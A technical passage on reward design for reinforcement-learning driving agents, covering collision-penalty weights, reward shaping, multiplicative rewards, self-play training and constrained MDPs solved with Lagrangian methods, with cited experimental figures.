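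| Weight on arrival | Reached the target | Collided or left the road | Mean speed | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.75 m/s | 24 km |
| 5 | 13.6% | 2.8% | 2.78 m/s | 30 km |
| 10 | 68.2% | 2.2% | 11.16 m/s | 85 km |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 18.36 m/s | 275 km |

The last column is calculated from the average distance and the share of drives that ended in a collision or off the road. With the heaviest relative penalties, the truck moved at walking pace and had more than ten times as many crashes per kilometre as the fastest truck. It spent much longer on the road among cars travelling at 15 m/s or more, and it had learned less about driving. The paper doesn't state how many training runs each row is based on. If each row covers 500 drives, as in the study's earlier tests, the difference between 2.6% and 0.8% is only nine drives. The differences in speed, however,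 are too large to be due to chance in testing.

*DriveVLM-RL* reports a similar pattern. The agent that hardly moved had a collision rate of 0.083 per drive, less than a third of the fastest baseline's, but it had extremely many collisions per kilometre. A per-drive collision rate can therefore make a very slow car look safe only because it covers less distance.

A further test by Pathare and colleagues gives some idea of whether crawling was the best policy or the learning had failed. They raised the loss for each hazard to 1,000 euros, the full cost they had assumed, and left the arrival payment at 2.78 euros. Five trained models averaged 2.14 m/s, reached the target in 2.5% of drives, and crashed or left the road in 6.2%. Based on the average costs and crash rates, these drives would score about −69 euros on average, while the fast truck in the last row of the table would score about −9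 euros under the same reward. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per step, the scores are roughly −15 and −6 euros, so the fast truck still does better.

On these figures, a much better policy existed and the agent didn't find it, which supports the case for lenient penalties. But the estimate leaves out near collisions, which carry the same penalty and don't appear in the results. If the fast truck had six more near collisions per hundred drives than the slow one, the gap without discounting would disappear.

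The rest of the reward also contributed to the crawling. When Pathare and colleagues divided the energy and driver costs by the distance covered in each step, and kept the 1,000-euro losses unchanged, the average speed rose to 14.42 m/s. The truck reached its target in 73% of drives and crashed or left the road in 3.5%. An agent can evidently learn to drive under a heavy penalty if the rest of the reward makes progress worthwhile from the start.

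An older experiment shows more simply how a heavier weight on risk leads to caution. *Safe and Efficient Manoeuvring for Emergency Vehicles in Autonomous Traffic* (2022) varied the weights on collision risk and average speed. Without the risk term, the collision rate was considerably higher. As the weight on risk approached 1.0, the emergency vehicle slowed drastically, and at 1.0 it drove at 7 m/s, the minimum speed the simulation allowed.

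### Raising the penalty during training

Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value, which addresses the crawling. In the highway example, such a schedule would have to keep the penalty below roughly 0.4 divided by the crash rate per second, ignoring lost future reward, for fast driving to score better than slow driving. At a crash rate of 1.1% per second, the limit is about 36. When the car has become ten times safer, the limit is 360, and at one crash per million kilometres it is 13 million. With a penalty just below the limit, the car still gains reward by crashing less, but not by driving slowly.

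To follow this schedule, the designer has to know how often the car currently crashes. This becomes hard by the end, when waiting for ten crashes would take more than ten years of driving. The schedule also assumes that the car keeps improving. If it stops improving, perhaps because its sensors miss vehicles hidden behind a lorry, raising the penalty further makes slow driving the best policy. The designer then doesn't get a fast, safe car, though slow driving may well be the right result for a car that can't see enough to drive fast safely.

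The policy must also remain able to change. By the time the penalty is large, a trained agent may try few new actions, and its value estimates still reflect the smaller penalty. The schedule doesn't remove the noise either. If the penalty stays near the limit, the standard deviation of the reward per second is about 0.4 divided by the square root of the crash rate, so it grows from about 4 at the start to 2,300 at the end as crashes become rarer. Gradual increases therefore help an untrained agent start driving, but they don't make the last and rarest crashes easier to learn from.

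Pathare and colleagues tested a curriculum that added reward terms in stages but applied the full collision penalty from the first step. Their agent trained for 700,000 steps on hazards and driver costs, then for 500,000 with energy costs added, and for another 500,000 with the payment for arrival added. With costs divided by distance, the agent reached its target in 73.5% of drives, compared with 73.25% for an agent trained on the complete reward throughout. The result counts against adding reward terms in stages in this task, but the experiment didn't test a rising collision penalty.

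### Varying only the collision weight

The truck experiment changed the reward for arrival and kept the penalties fixed, whereas Sisask and colleagues varied the collision weight, in simulated city traffic. They assigned each car a random weight between 0 and 1 and gave that weight to the network as an input, so that one policy could drive with different degrees of caution. They recorded collisions during the last tenth of a single training run.

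A very small penalty clearly led to more collisions. At least one car had a penalty weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with the 19% expected if the weight had no effect. Pairs in which both cars had weights that low made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. But when one car had a low weight, the other car's weight made little difference. A larger penalty can't give a car control over other drivers, and Sisask and colleagues suggest that a single driver can do only so much to avoid a collision.

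Driving off the road had its own penalty weight, and the benefit of raising it levelled off early. Cars with a weight of 0.25 left the road as rarely as cars with a weight of 1. Sisask and colleagues think that hitting the road edge brings so little advantage that even a modest penalty outweighs it. They don't report speed for the different weights, so we can't tell how much the extra caution reduced performance.

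In smaller tests on other tasks, performance could fall when the penalty was too large. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a car to recover from a skid and avoid an obstacle, with a success rate of 81.8% over 100 trials. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, apparently because the car became too cautious during the recovery. In the simulated crowds of *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), agents reached their destinations most reliably with a collision penalty of about 0.05 and less reliably with larger or smaller penalties.

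The test with the most training runs is a robotics experiment in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026). Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars that it couldn't sense. The arm could learn roughly where the pillars stood because their layout hardly changed. Hao used 30 random seeds for the standard penalty of 0.2 per step inside a pillar, then raised the penalty to 5 and to 10, with ten seeds each.

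Raising the collision penalty to 5, which is 25 times the original, made no clear difference to the clearance or to the share of attempts that reached the target without a collision. A penalty of 10 reduced the collision rate from 6.5% to 1.0%, but the share of attempts that ended neither in a collision nor at the target rose from about 1% to 9%. As a result, the arm reached its target without a collision slightly less often, in 90.2% of attempts instead of 92.5%.

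Hao also measured the arm's clearance from the pillars. With the largest penalty, the average rose from 9.6 to 17.3 millimetres, but only three of the ten seeds left more than 20 millimetres. When Hao tested the arms with pillars 25 millimetres larger in radius than in training, only two of the ten still reached the target safely in at least half of their attempts. An even larger penalty might have done better, as Hao acknowledges, but it could also have outweighed the reward for reaching the target. Hao attributes the thin margins to the penalty applying only on contact. A path one millimetre from a pillar therefore incurs no more penalty than one five centimetres away, and the shorter path earns the higher reward.

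## Building a better single reward

A driving reward that penalises only collisions has the same weakness as the reward for Hao's robot arm. Following a lorry at two metres scores as well as following it at fifty until the lorry brakes. Designers who want to keep a single reward can add a term for danger, replace the sum with a different formula, train one policy on many sets of weights, or set the weights in monetary terms.

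### Penalising danger before a crash

A dense safety term gives the car feedback throughout the drive, not only in the rare event of a crash. One such term uses the time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car at 30 m/s that is 40 metres behind a lorry at 20 m/s has a time to collision of four seconds. But this measure doesn't detect steady tailgating, because two vehicles at the same speed never meet, however small the gap. A term based on the distance itself does detect it, but a distance that suits a town street is far too short for a highway.

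Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, propose a risk term that takes distance and speed into account:

risk = [ ((|dx| − cx)/rx)^Px + ((|dy| − cy)/ry)^Py + 1 ]^(−P)

Here dx and dy are the distances between the centres of two vehicles along and across the road. The distances at which the vehicles touch are cx and cy, and rx and ry are the extra clearances the designer wants. The exponents control how sharply the risk falls. With the paper's values for a car directly behind another, the risk is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. These figures assume that a negative difference counts as zero. Otherwise the sideways term would be large for a vehicle straight ahead, and the calculated risk would be close to zero.

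Abouelazm and colleagues calculate the risk once with fixed clearances and once with clearances that depend on speed. The second set comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a method for working out safe distances in the worst case. It assumes that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as possible, while the car behind accelerates for a reaction time ρ and then brakes gently:

rx = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_front²/(2·b_max)

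The first three terms give the stopping distance of the vehicle behind, and the last gives the stopping distance of the vehicle in front. The paper uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration a of 6 m/s², and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s². With these values, two vehicles travelling at 6 m/s, the top speed in the experiment, need a gap of 7.4 metres. At 30 m/s, they need 79 metres. For vehicles on crossing paths, a penalty based on time to collision replaces the speed-dependent term.

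In the full reward, the two risk values each have a weight of 0.5, and progress at top speed earns 1 point per step, so the greatest possible risk exactly cancels the reward for driving at top speed. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 25 to 50 points, depending on speed. Leaving the road subtracts 50 points.

To test the reward, DQN agents were trained to cross intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, using a camera and a laser scanner. They were then tested at three intersections not used in training. The table compares the full reward with a version that lacks the risk term but still rewards progress, lane keeping, a suitable speed and comfort. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

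| Density | Risk term | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 3.26 m/s |
| 0.5 | Yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 3.47 m/s |
| 0.75 | No | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 3.13 m/s |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 3.11 m/s |
| 1.0 | No | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 2.91 m/s |
| 1.0 | Yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 2.78 m/s |

The risk term reduced collisions by an average of 21 percentage points with little change in speed. But the share of cars that left the road rose by almost 10 points, which cancels nearly half of the gain. The paper describes the rise in cars leaving the road in dense traffic as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. But the reward doesn't clearly favor that trade-off, because it penalizes leaving the road at least as heavily as a collision. A more likely cause is that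 the risk term responds to vehicles and obstacles before a collision but doesn't respond to the edge of the road as a car approaches it, so the agent learned to avoid vehicles and obstacles by steering off the road.

### Rewarding behaviour instead of outcomes

A small gap to the car ahead may frighten the passengers, but it injures nobody unless a crash follows. A penalty for small gaps is therefore mainly reward shaping, which means adding reward for behaviour the designer expects to help, on top of the reward for the outcome. Shaping can speed up learning considerably, because the car can learn that tailgating is dangerous without crashing, but it can also change which policy earns the most reward.

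Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed, and arguably in two more. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, keep away from other vehicles, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. These habits are reasonable, but each leads to worse driving in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable vehicle.

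Suppose the reward deducts 0.1 points for changing lanes and 1 point for a crash, and a vehicle in the next lane starts to swerve. If staying put carries a 5% risk of a crash and moving away carries none, the car loses an average of 0.05 points by staying and 0.1 by moving. It therefore scores higher by staying, leaving aside the future reward lost in a crash.

Agents can also exploit shaping in ways that are harder to foresee. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) describes such a case in Roach, a popular driving agent for CARLA. Roach's reward includes a bonus for matching a target speed set by a hand-written rule. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car collects the bonus at every step. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some agents learned to sit through the green phase and wait for the next red one. Many eventually stopped doing this,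 but the final policy still slowed down more than usual as it approached a green light.

Knox and colleagues warn that shaping may help an agent learn faster while making the best policy under the shaped reward worse than before. A designer who sees the faster learning has no reason to suspect a problem. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately and reporting the return with and without shaping.

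### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this danger. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is high for promising states and low for dangerous ones. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

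Over a drive of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero in every state that ends the drive, the total is −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the policy because the starting state doesn't. If the drive never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded, so the total is the same. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the equivalent result for single decisions. The optimal value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s), so the best action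 remains the best.

For example, let the potential be −5 while the car is tailgating and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.8. The car loses 4 points when it closes in on the lorry, gains 1 for each further second it stays there, and gains 5 when it drops back. If it stays for two further seconds before dropping back, the discounted sum is −4 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 2.56 = 0. The positive rewards for staying close don't create an incentive to tailgate, because they only offset part of the initial loss. That immediate loss of 4 points gives a learning algorithm a signal of the danger long before the first crash.

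Because final states must have potential zero, a car that crashes while tailgating gets its 5 points back at the moment of the crash. A designer may find this absurd and give the crash a potential of −5 as well. The shaping then adds a collision penalty of 4 points in the second of the crash, and the guarantee no longer holds. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies the method to circuit layout, has a similar leftover term that depends on the finished layout. Unless that term is the same for all layouts, it can change which layout scores best.

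The lane-change penalty can't be written as a difference of potentials. A car that moves right and then back left returns to its original lane but is penalized twice. Without discounting, the differences in potential over such a round trip would add up to zero. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that isn't a difference of potentials may change the best policy. They also traced some well-known errors in shaping to rewards that lacked this form.

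Because no choice of potential changes the ranking, the designer can estimate the potential roughly and even revise it during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does. A poor choice can still slow learning down, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial action-value estimates include the potentials. A well-chosen potential therefore gives the agent a better first guess at those values.

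For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't repair a wrong objective. If the original reward scores fast driving with a crash every 13.5 seconds as highly as slow, safe driving, so does the shaped reward. Abouelazm and colleagues' risk term doesn't have the potential-based form, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but it can make tailgating earn less reward than keeping a safe distance where the collision penalty is too small to do so. Designers who use potential-based shaping have to set the collision penalty correctly first.

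### Multiplying instead of adding

In a sum, enough progress can make up for any amount of danger. Jaeger and colleagues' CaRL reward multiplies progress by safety factors instead:

reward = RC · p₁ · p₂ · … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the step. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and smaller while it breaks the rule. A collision ends the drive and subtracts a terminal penalty T of 1 point. Since a route has only 100 points, the car can't earn endless reward by waiting at traffic lights.

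The product works well on a fixed route without discounting. With a factor of 0.9 for speeding, a car that speeds all the way collects 90 points instead of 100, however fast it goes. Discounting weakens this protection because a faster car collects its points sooner. On a very long route, a car at 30 m/s collects one and a half times as many points per second, before the penalty, as a car at 20 m/s, so speeding increases the total discounted reward if the factor is above two thirds. The product also has no effect on a stationary car, because its progress is already zero. Jaeger and colleagues therefore allow a penalty to continue for several steps, so that it still applies when the car moves again.

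Their experiments suggest that the simpler reward is easier to optimise at scale. They trained PPO agents with Roach's reward and with their own, using different mini-batch sizes (the number of steps averaged over in each update). The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty that gets stricter with each infraction. Each result is the average of five training runs.

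| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the Roach agent often stood still, because it earned the bonuses for position and orientation even while parked. The CaRL agent had no such bonuses, and its score rose. This mattered because large mini-batches allow training to be spread over many simulators. Jaeger and colleagues then trained with 300 million steps, 30 times as many as earlier work, and tested the result on 36 CARLA routes with dangerous situations.

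| Driver | Driving score | Route completed | Rate of collisions with vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (hand-written rules) | 73 | 100% | 0.18 |
| CaRL | 64 | 82% | 0.36 |
| PlanT (imitation) | 62 | 96% | 0.43 |
| Roach | 22 | 77% | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive (reinforcement learning) | 7 | 39% | 2.55 |

CaRL was by far the best of the drivers trained with reinforcement learning. It was 31% faster than PDM-Lite, which has advance information about the type of dangerous situation ahead. But CaRL had far more training than Roach as well as a different reward. In the smaller experiment, the best scores with the two rewards were only four points apart, so most of the improvement came from the scale that the new reward made possible. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, CaRL scored 90.6 out of 100 when the other vehicles reacted to it, more than any other learned driver but less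 than the 92.1 of a rule-based one.

For the nuPlan tests, Jaeger and colleagues had to add a constant bonus to the reward for every step the car survived. Each simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car has already finished its route, and without the bonus, a collision after that point would not have reduced the car's total reward.

As with any reward that ends the drive at a crash, how much the agent loses by crashing depends on how much it had left to earn. A CaRL agent loses 51 points if it collides halfway along the route, but at most 2 if it collides in the last hundredth. CaRL's reward also fails Knox and colleagues' first crash test, because a car that crashes halfway gets 49 points and a parked car gets none.

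Suppose a stopped lorry blocks the road halfway along the route, and the only way past it is dangerous. Waiting earns nothing more. Trying to pass earns 50 points if the car then completes the route and loses 1 if it collides. Ignoring discounting and the softer penalties, trying to pass scores higher than waiting if it has more than about a 2% chance of success. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the terminal penalty small so that an untrained car still tries to drive. Their trained car collided relatively rarely because on most of the test routes it had to avoid collisions to finish. They tested it only in simulation, at up to 80 km/h and with perfect information about its surroundings, and didn't consider problems specific to highways.

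### One policy for many weightings

Designers usually have to choose the reward weights before they know how the trained car will drive. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a single policy for a range of weights. In its system, Gigaflow, cars learn by driving among copies of themselves.

Gigaflow's reward is an ordinary weighted sum. A car gains points for reaching waypoints and its destination, for driving forward, and for staying aligned with and centred in its lane. It loses points for collisions, with an extra penalty at high speed, and for leaving the road, running a red light, reversing, and accelerating or braking harshly. It also receives a small penalty for each step in which it moves. As in Sisask and colleagues' experiment, the network receives each car's random reward weights as an input. After training, the user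 can make the same network drive more cautiously or more aggressively by changing those weights. For instance, lowering the weight on red lights makes the car more likely to run them.

The random weights also produce different kinds of driver. A car can't see the other cars' weights, so it has to allow for a nearby car whose reward puts little weight on collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added further hazards by having up to 5% of cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

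A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight GPUs. The algorithm discarded about 80% of this experience, mostly uneventful driving in which one action was hardly better than another. The scale of the run and the erratic traffic both help with the problem that crashes are too rare to learn from. Even at one incident per 3 million kilometres, the run would include over 500, and in such traffic there must have been far more.

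For the safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every car weights that put safety first. The cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco.

The Gigaflow result is the strongest evidence that a combined reward can produce safe driving. With enough varied experience, a car trained on one weighted sum almost never crashed in simulated city traffic, so a weighted sum doesn't have to lead to reckless driving. The result doesn't show that the car would be safer than a human on a real road. The distances and times imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, all the other cars used the same policy with the same cautious weights, and the test had less random disturbance than the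 training. But the simulator also counts incidents that would never appear in a police report, which makes Gigaflow look worse in a comparison with human drivers.

The Gigaflow car did less well among other kinds of driver. In 44,097 short scenes based on recorded traffic, it was involved in 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that only five were avoidable and the car's fault. Most of the rest were due to the other simulated vehicles or to scenes that began with a collision. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so five collisions amount to one in less than 900 kilometres. Such scenes contain more difficult encounters than ordinary driving does, but the gap between 900 and 3 million kilometres suggests that the safety record depends heavily on the surrounding traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the related concern that cars trained only with copies of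 themselves may behave in ways that people don't expect.

The training also avoided one conflict between safety and speed instead of resolving it. Discounting reduces the value of rewards that come after a long wait at a red light, so a car might score higher by running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training to remove this incentive. They report that the trained cars also wait at much longer lights. But the cars learned this habit at short lights, and further training with long ones might undo it.

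Such a system can easily go wrong, as Sisask and colleagues found when they built a smaller version. On one set of CARLA routes, their two networks had driving scores of 29 and 30, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The better network collided with vehicles at broadly similar rates to Gigaflow, but it often broke traffic rules. They examined 110 red-light violations and attributed 16% to reward hacking. In those cases, the car drove around the stop line on the wrong side of the road, because the penalty applied only to crossing the line, which didn't extend across the oncoming lane.

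The cars also relied on one another's cooperation. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction and would have collided if neither slowed down. None collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way to the car from the side road. A human driver on the main road would expect to have priority, so the same behaviour could cause a crash. Sisask and colleagues used networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and much less experience, so their results don't disprove the original ones. No setting of the weights would have corrected the stop-line error, though, because the reward measured the wrong thing.

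### Setting the weights in money

Even if a policy accepts many weights, someone still has to choose among them. Knox and colleagues propose using a currency as the unit of reward. The designer then has to put a monetary value on a crash and on an hour, and can compare those values with figures from outside the simulator. Governments already use a value of travel time and a value of a statistical life to decide whether a road improvement is worth its cost. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

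This example uses round numbers, not official government values. An hour is worth $20 and a statistical life $10 million. One crash in a hundred kills someone, and injuries and damage add an average of $50,000 per crash, so the average crash costs $150,000. A car with one occupant saves 16.7 seconds per kilometre by driving at 30 m/s instead of 20 m/s. Over a million kilometres, it saves 4,630 hours, worth about $93,000. Driving at 30 m/s is therefore worthwhile only if it causes less than one extra crash per 1.6 million kilometres.

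The same conversion gives a rough price for a crash under highway-env's default reward, one that few designers would accept if they saw it in dollars. With γ = 0.99, fast driving breaks even at one crash per 8.2 kilometres, over which the car saves 137 seconds. If time is worth $20 an hour, the price of a crash is 76 cents. With γ = 0.8, the price is about 4 cents.

Expressing the reward in money makes the exchange rate between safety and performance visible, but it doesn't make the reward easier to learn from. In the units of highway-env's original reward, the crash penalty in this example would be about 22 million points. A penalty that large brings back the problems of noisy learning and of vehicles that crawl, like Pathare and colleagues' truck, whose reward was also in money.

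The prices themselves also raise objections. The passengers save the time, while pedestrians and other drivers bear part of the risk. With four people in the car, the time saved is worth four times as much as with one, so the reward favors driving that puts pedestrians in more danger, though they gain nothing. If the designer used each passenger's own value of time, the reward would favor more dangerous driving when the passenger is well paid. Knox and colleagues note that the people affected by a self-driving car, and the weight their interests deserve, vary with the place and the situation, so a single set of prices may not suit every drive.

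Such a reward ignores anything without a price, so it can easily leave out pedestrians' fear and respect for traffic law. A value based on small risks that people accept for themselves is also a poor guide to the risks that a company may impose on others. Even slow driving carries some risk, so it is hard to maintain, as some people do, that no amount of saved time can justify a death. But a regulator can reasonably decide how many crashes are acceptable without deciding what each is worth, and a weighted sum cannot directly express that decision.

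## Giving safety a budget instead of a weight

A regulator might decide that at most one trip in a hundred may end in a crash. A designer can give this limit to the learning algorithm without converting it into a penalty. The reward then measures only performance, a separate signal counts crashes, and the algorithm searches for the fastest driving that stays within the limit.

### The constrained MDP

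A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second signal, the cost, and a limit on it, the safety budget d. In the simplest case, the cost c is 1 in a step with a crash and 0 in every other step. The problem is to find the policy that

maximises E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

If a crash ends the trip, the total cost of a trip is either 0 or 1. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash, so d = 0.01 allows a crash on one trip in a hundred. Many papers discount the cost as well as the reward, which changes the meaning of d. With a discount factor of 0.98 per second, a crash 40 seconds into the trip counts as less than half a crash, so a car can meet the budget while crashing on more than one trip in a hundred.

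Some driving simulators already treat safety as a separate signal. In highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.envs.two_way_env*, the car starts at 30 m/s behind three slower vehicles on a two-way road and can overtake only in the left lane, against oncoming traffic. The developers describe the task as a constrained MDP, with a reward for progress and a constraint for safety. The collision penalty is 0, while the reward includes up to 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for driving in the left lane. An agent trained on this reward alone has an incentive to stay in that lane, and only the loss of future reward discourages a crash. The settings include a constraint value for the left lane, but the code for this road has no function that reports it as a cost, so a user may have to add one.

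The driving simulator MetaDrive does report a cost separately from the reward. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the cost is 1 at each step where the car has hit something or left the road. But the default reward also gives −5 for the same events, so a designer who adds a budget counts each of these events twice. The built-in penalty hardly matters, because progress earns 1 point per metre and the penalty equals the reward for only five metres of driving. A much larger penalty could make the car drive more slowly than the budget requires.

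### Two speeds and one budget

Suppose a car can drive in only two ways. A slow trip averages 20 m/s and never ends in a crash. A fast trip averages 30 m/s and ends in a crash 2% of the time. The budget allows at most 1% of trips to end in a crash. If the car drives fast on a share q of its trips, its average speed per trip is 20 + 10q m/s and 2q% of its trips end in a crash, so q can be at most one half. The best policy chooses fast or slow with equal probability before each trip, which gives an average of 25 m/s and uses the whole budget.

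Now replace the budget with a fixed weight w, in m/s per percentage point of crash risk. The score of a policy is

20 + 10q − w·2q = 20 + (10 − 2w)·q

If w is below 5, the bracket is positive and the car's best policy is to drive fast on every trip, which gives twice the permitted crash rate. If w is above 5, its best policy is to drive slowly on every trip, which leaves the budget unused. At exactly 5, every mix scores 20, including always driving fast, so no weight makes the equal mix the only best policy.

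Szepesvári gives a smaller example with the same structure in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An agent starts in a left or a right state, and only its first step counts. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward. On the right it can only stay, which earns +1 on both. The constraint is that the second reward must average at least zero.

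If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, the starts on the right contribute 0.2 to the second reward. The agent can then move in a quarter of its starts on the left without violating the constraint, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and its main reward averages 0.4. A deterministic policy must either always stay, which earns only 0.2, or always move, which violates the constraint. The best probability of moving depends on how often the agent starts on the left. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

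Solving the constrained problem also yields a weight on the constraint, called the optimal Lagrange multiplier. It is 5 for the car and 1 for Szepesvári's agent. Szepesvári explains why training with this weight in an ordinary combined reward does not reliably give the same policy. With the weight fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is always optimal, and the algorithm may well return it. The right mix is also optimal for that weight, but it earns the same combined reward as the other optimal policies.

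Random behaviour is hard to justify in a car, because engineers have to explain and reproduce what the car did. Szepesvári acknowledges this problem, and adds that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints can be computationally very hard. But in a constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy randomises in at most as many states as there are constraints, so a single crash budget requires randomness in at most one state.

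### Intermediate speeds and changing traffic

A real car can also drive at 25 m/s, and this often removes the need for a coin toss. Suppose the car can choose any speed v from 20 to 30 m/s, and its crash rate in per cent is

2·((v − 20)/10)²

The crash rate is still 0 at 20 m/s and 2% at 30 m/s, but it now rises slowly at first. A 1% budget allows 27.1 m/s on every trip, which is faster than the coin-tossing car's average. With a weight of 3.54 m/s per percentage point, the only best policy is to drive at that same speed, because at 27.1 m/s each further m/s adds 0.283 percentage points of risk, and 3.54 × 0.283 = 1.

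The agreement holds only while the traffic stays the same. The table shows what happens when the risk doubles at every speed, for instance in denser traffic, and when careless drivers add half a percentage point of risk at every speed.

| Traffic | Result with the weight kept at 3.54 | Speed that meets the 1% budget | Weight needed for that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1 m/s, 1.0% crashes | 27.1 m/s | 3.54 |
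| Risk doubled | 23.5 m/s, 0.5% crashes | 25 m/s | 2.5 |
| Half a point added | 27.1 m/s, 1.5% crashes | 25 m/s | 5 |

The old weight is too strict in one kind of traffic and too lenient in the other. The budget stays at 1%, although the car has to learn a new speed to meet it. This is an advantage if the designer cares about the crash rate itself, because they would otherwise have to find a new weight whenever the traffic changed. But if the designer chose the weight to reflect how bad a crash is, the results in the second column follow from that choice.

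### Adjusting the multiplier during training

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to let the algorithm find the weight. It combines the expected return J, the expected cost C and the budget d in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = J − λ·(C − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative. The policy changes to increase L, while λ changes to decrease it. The method is therefore called primal-dual, after the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable). Each round of training has four steps:

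1. The car drives a batch of trips with its current policy, and the simulator records rewards and costs separately.
2. The algorithm estimates the expected return and the expected cost from these trips, usually with a separate network for each.
3. It updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, as if λ were a fixed weight.
4. It replaces λ with λ + η·(C − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size η sets how quickly λ reacts.

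In the example with two speeds, let λ start at 0 and η be 0.6. The car first drives fast and crashes at twice the permitted rate. This exceeds the budget by one percentage point, so λ rises by 0.6 per round and reaches 5.4 after nine rounds. The car then drives slowly and never crashes, so λ falls to 4.8 and the car speeds up again. From then on it alternates between the two speeds. The average over these alternating rounds meets the budget, but half of the policies crash too often and the other half are needlessly slow, so the result depends on when training stops.

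A neural network changes more gradually than this car, so the swings are slower but can also be larger. λ keeps rising while the policy is still becoming safer, so by the time the cost reaches the budget, λ is too high. The policy then becomes too cautious, and λ takes many rounds to come down.

Szepesvári compared update rates in a simulated problem with one state and two actions. When the policy changed more slowly than λ, it settled on the correct mix after many oscillations. When λ changed more slowly, the policy kept swinging between the two extremes. Almost all the papers he had seen on learning algorithms of this type used the slower λ, but he had not seen a complete proof for slower policy updates either. The problem is milder if each weight has a single best speed, as in the example with intermediate speeds, where λ can settle at 3.54 if η is small enough. If no policy can meet the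 budget, however, λ rises without limit.

### Damping the oscillations

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, reduce the delay by adding a correction that acts at once. While the cost exceeds the budget, they replace λ in the policy update with

λ + α·(C − d)/‖∇C‖²

Here ‖∇C‖ is the size of the cost's gradient, which measures how much the cost changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. The correction is weaker when the gradient is larger, because a small parameter change is then enough to return to the budget and a large one would overshoot. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets roughly what share of the excess the correction is meant to remove in one step. The correction disappears once the cost is within the budget, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem.

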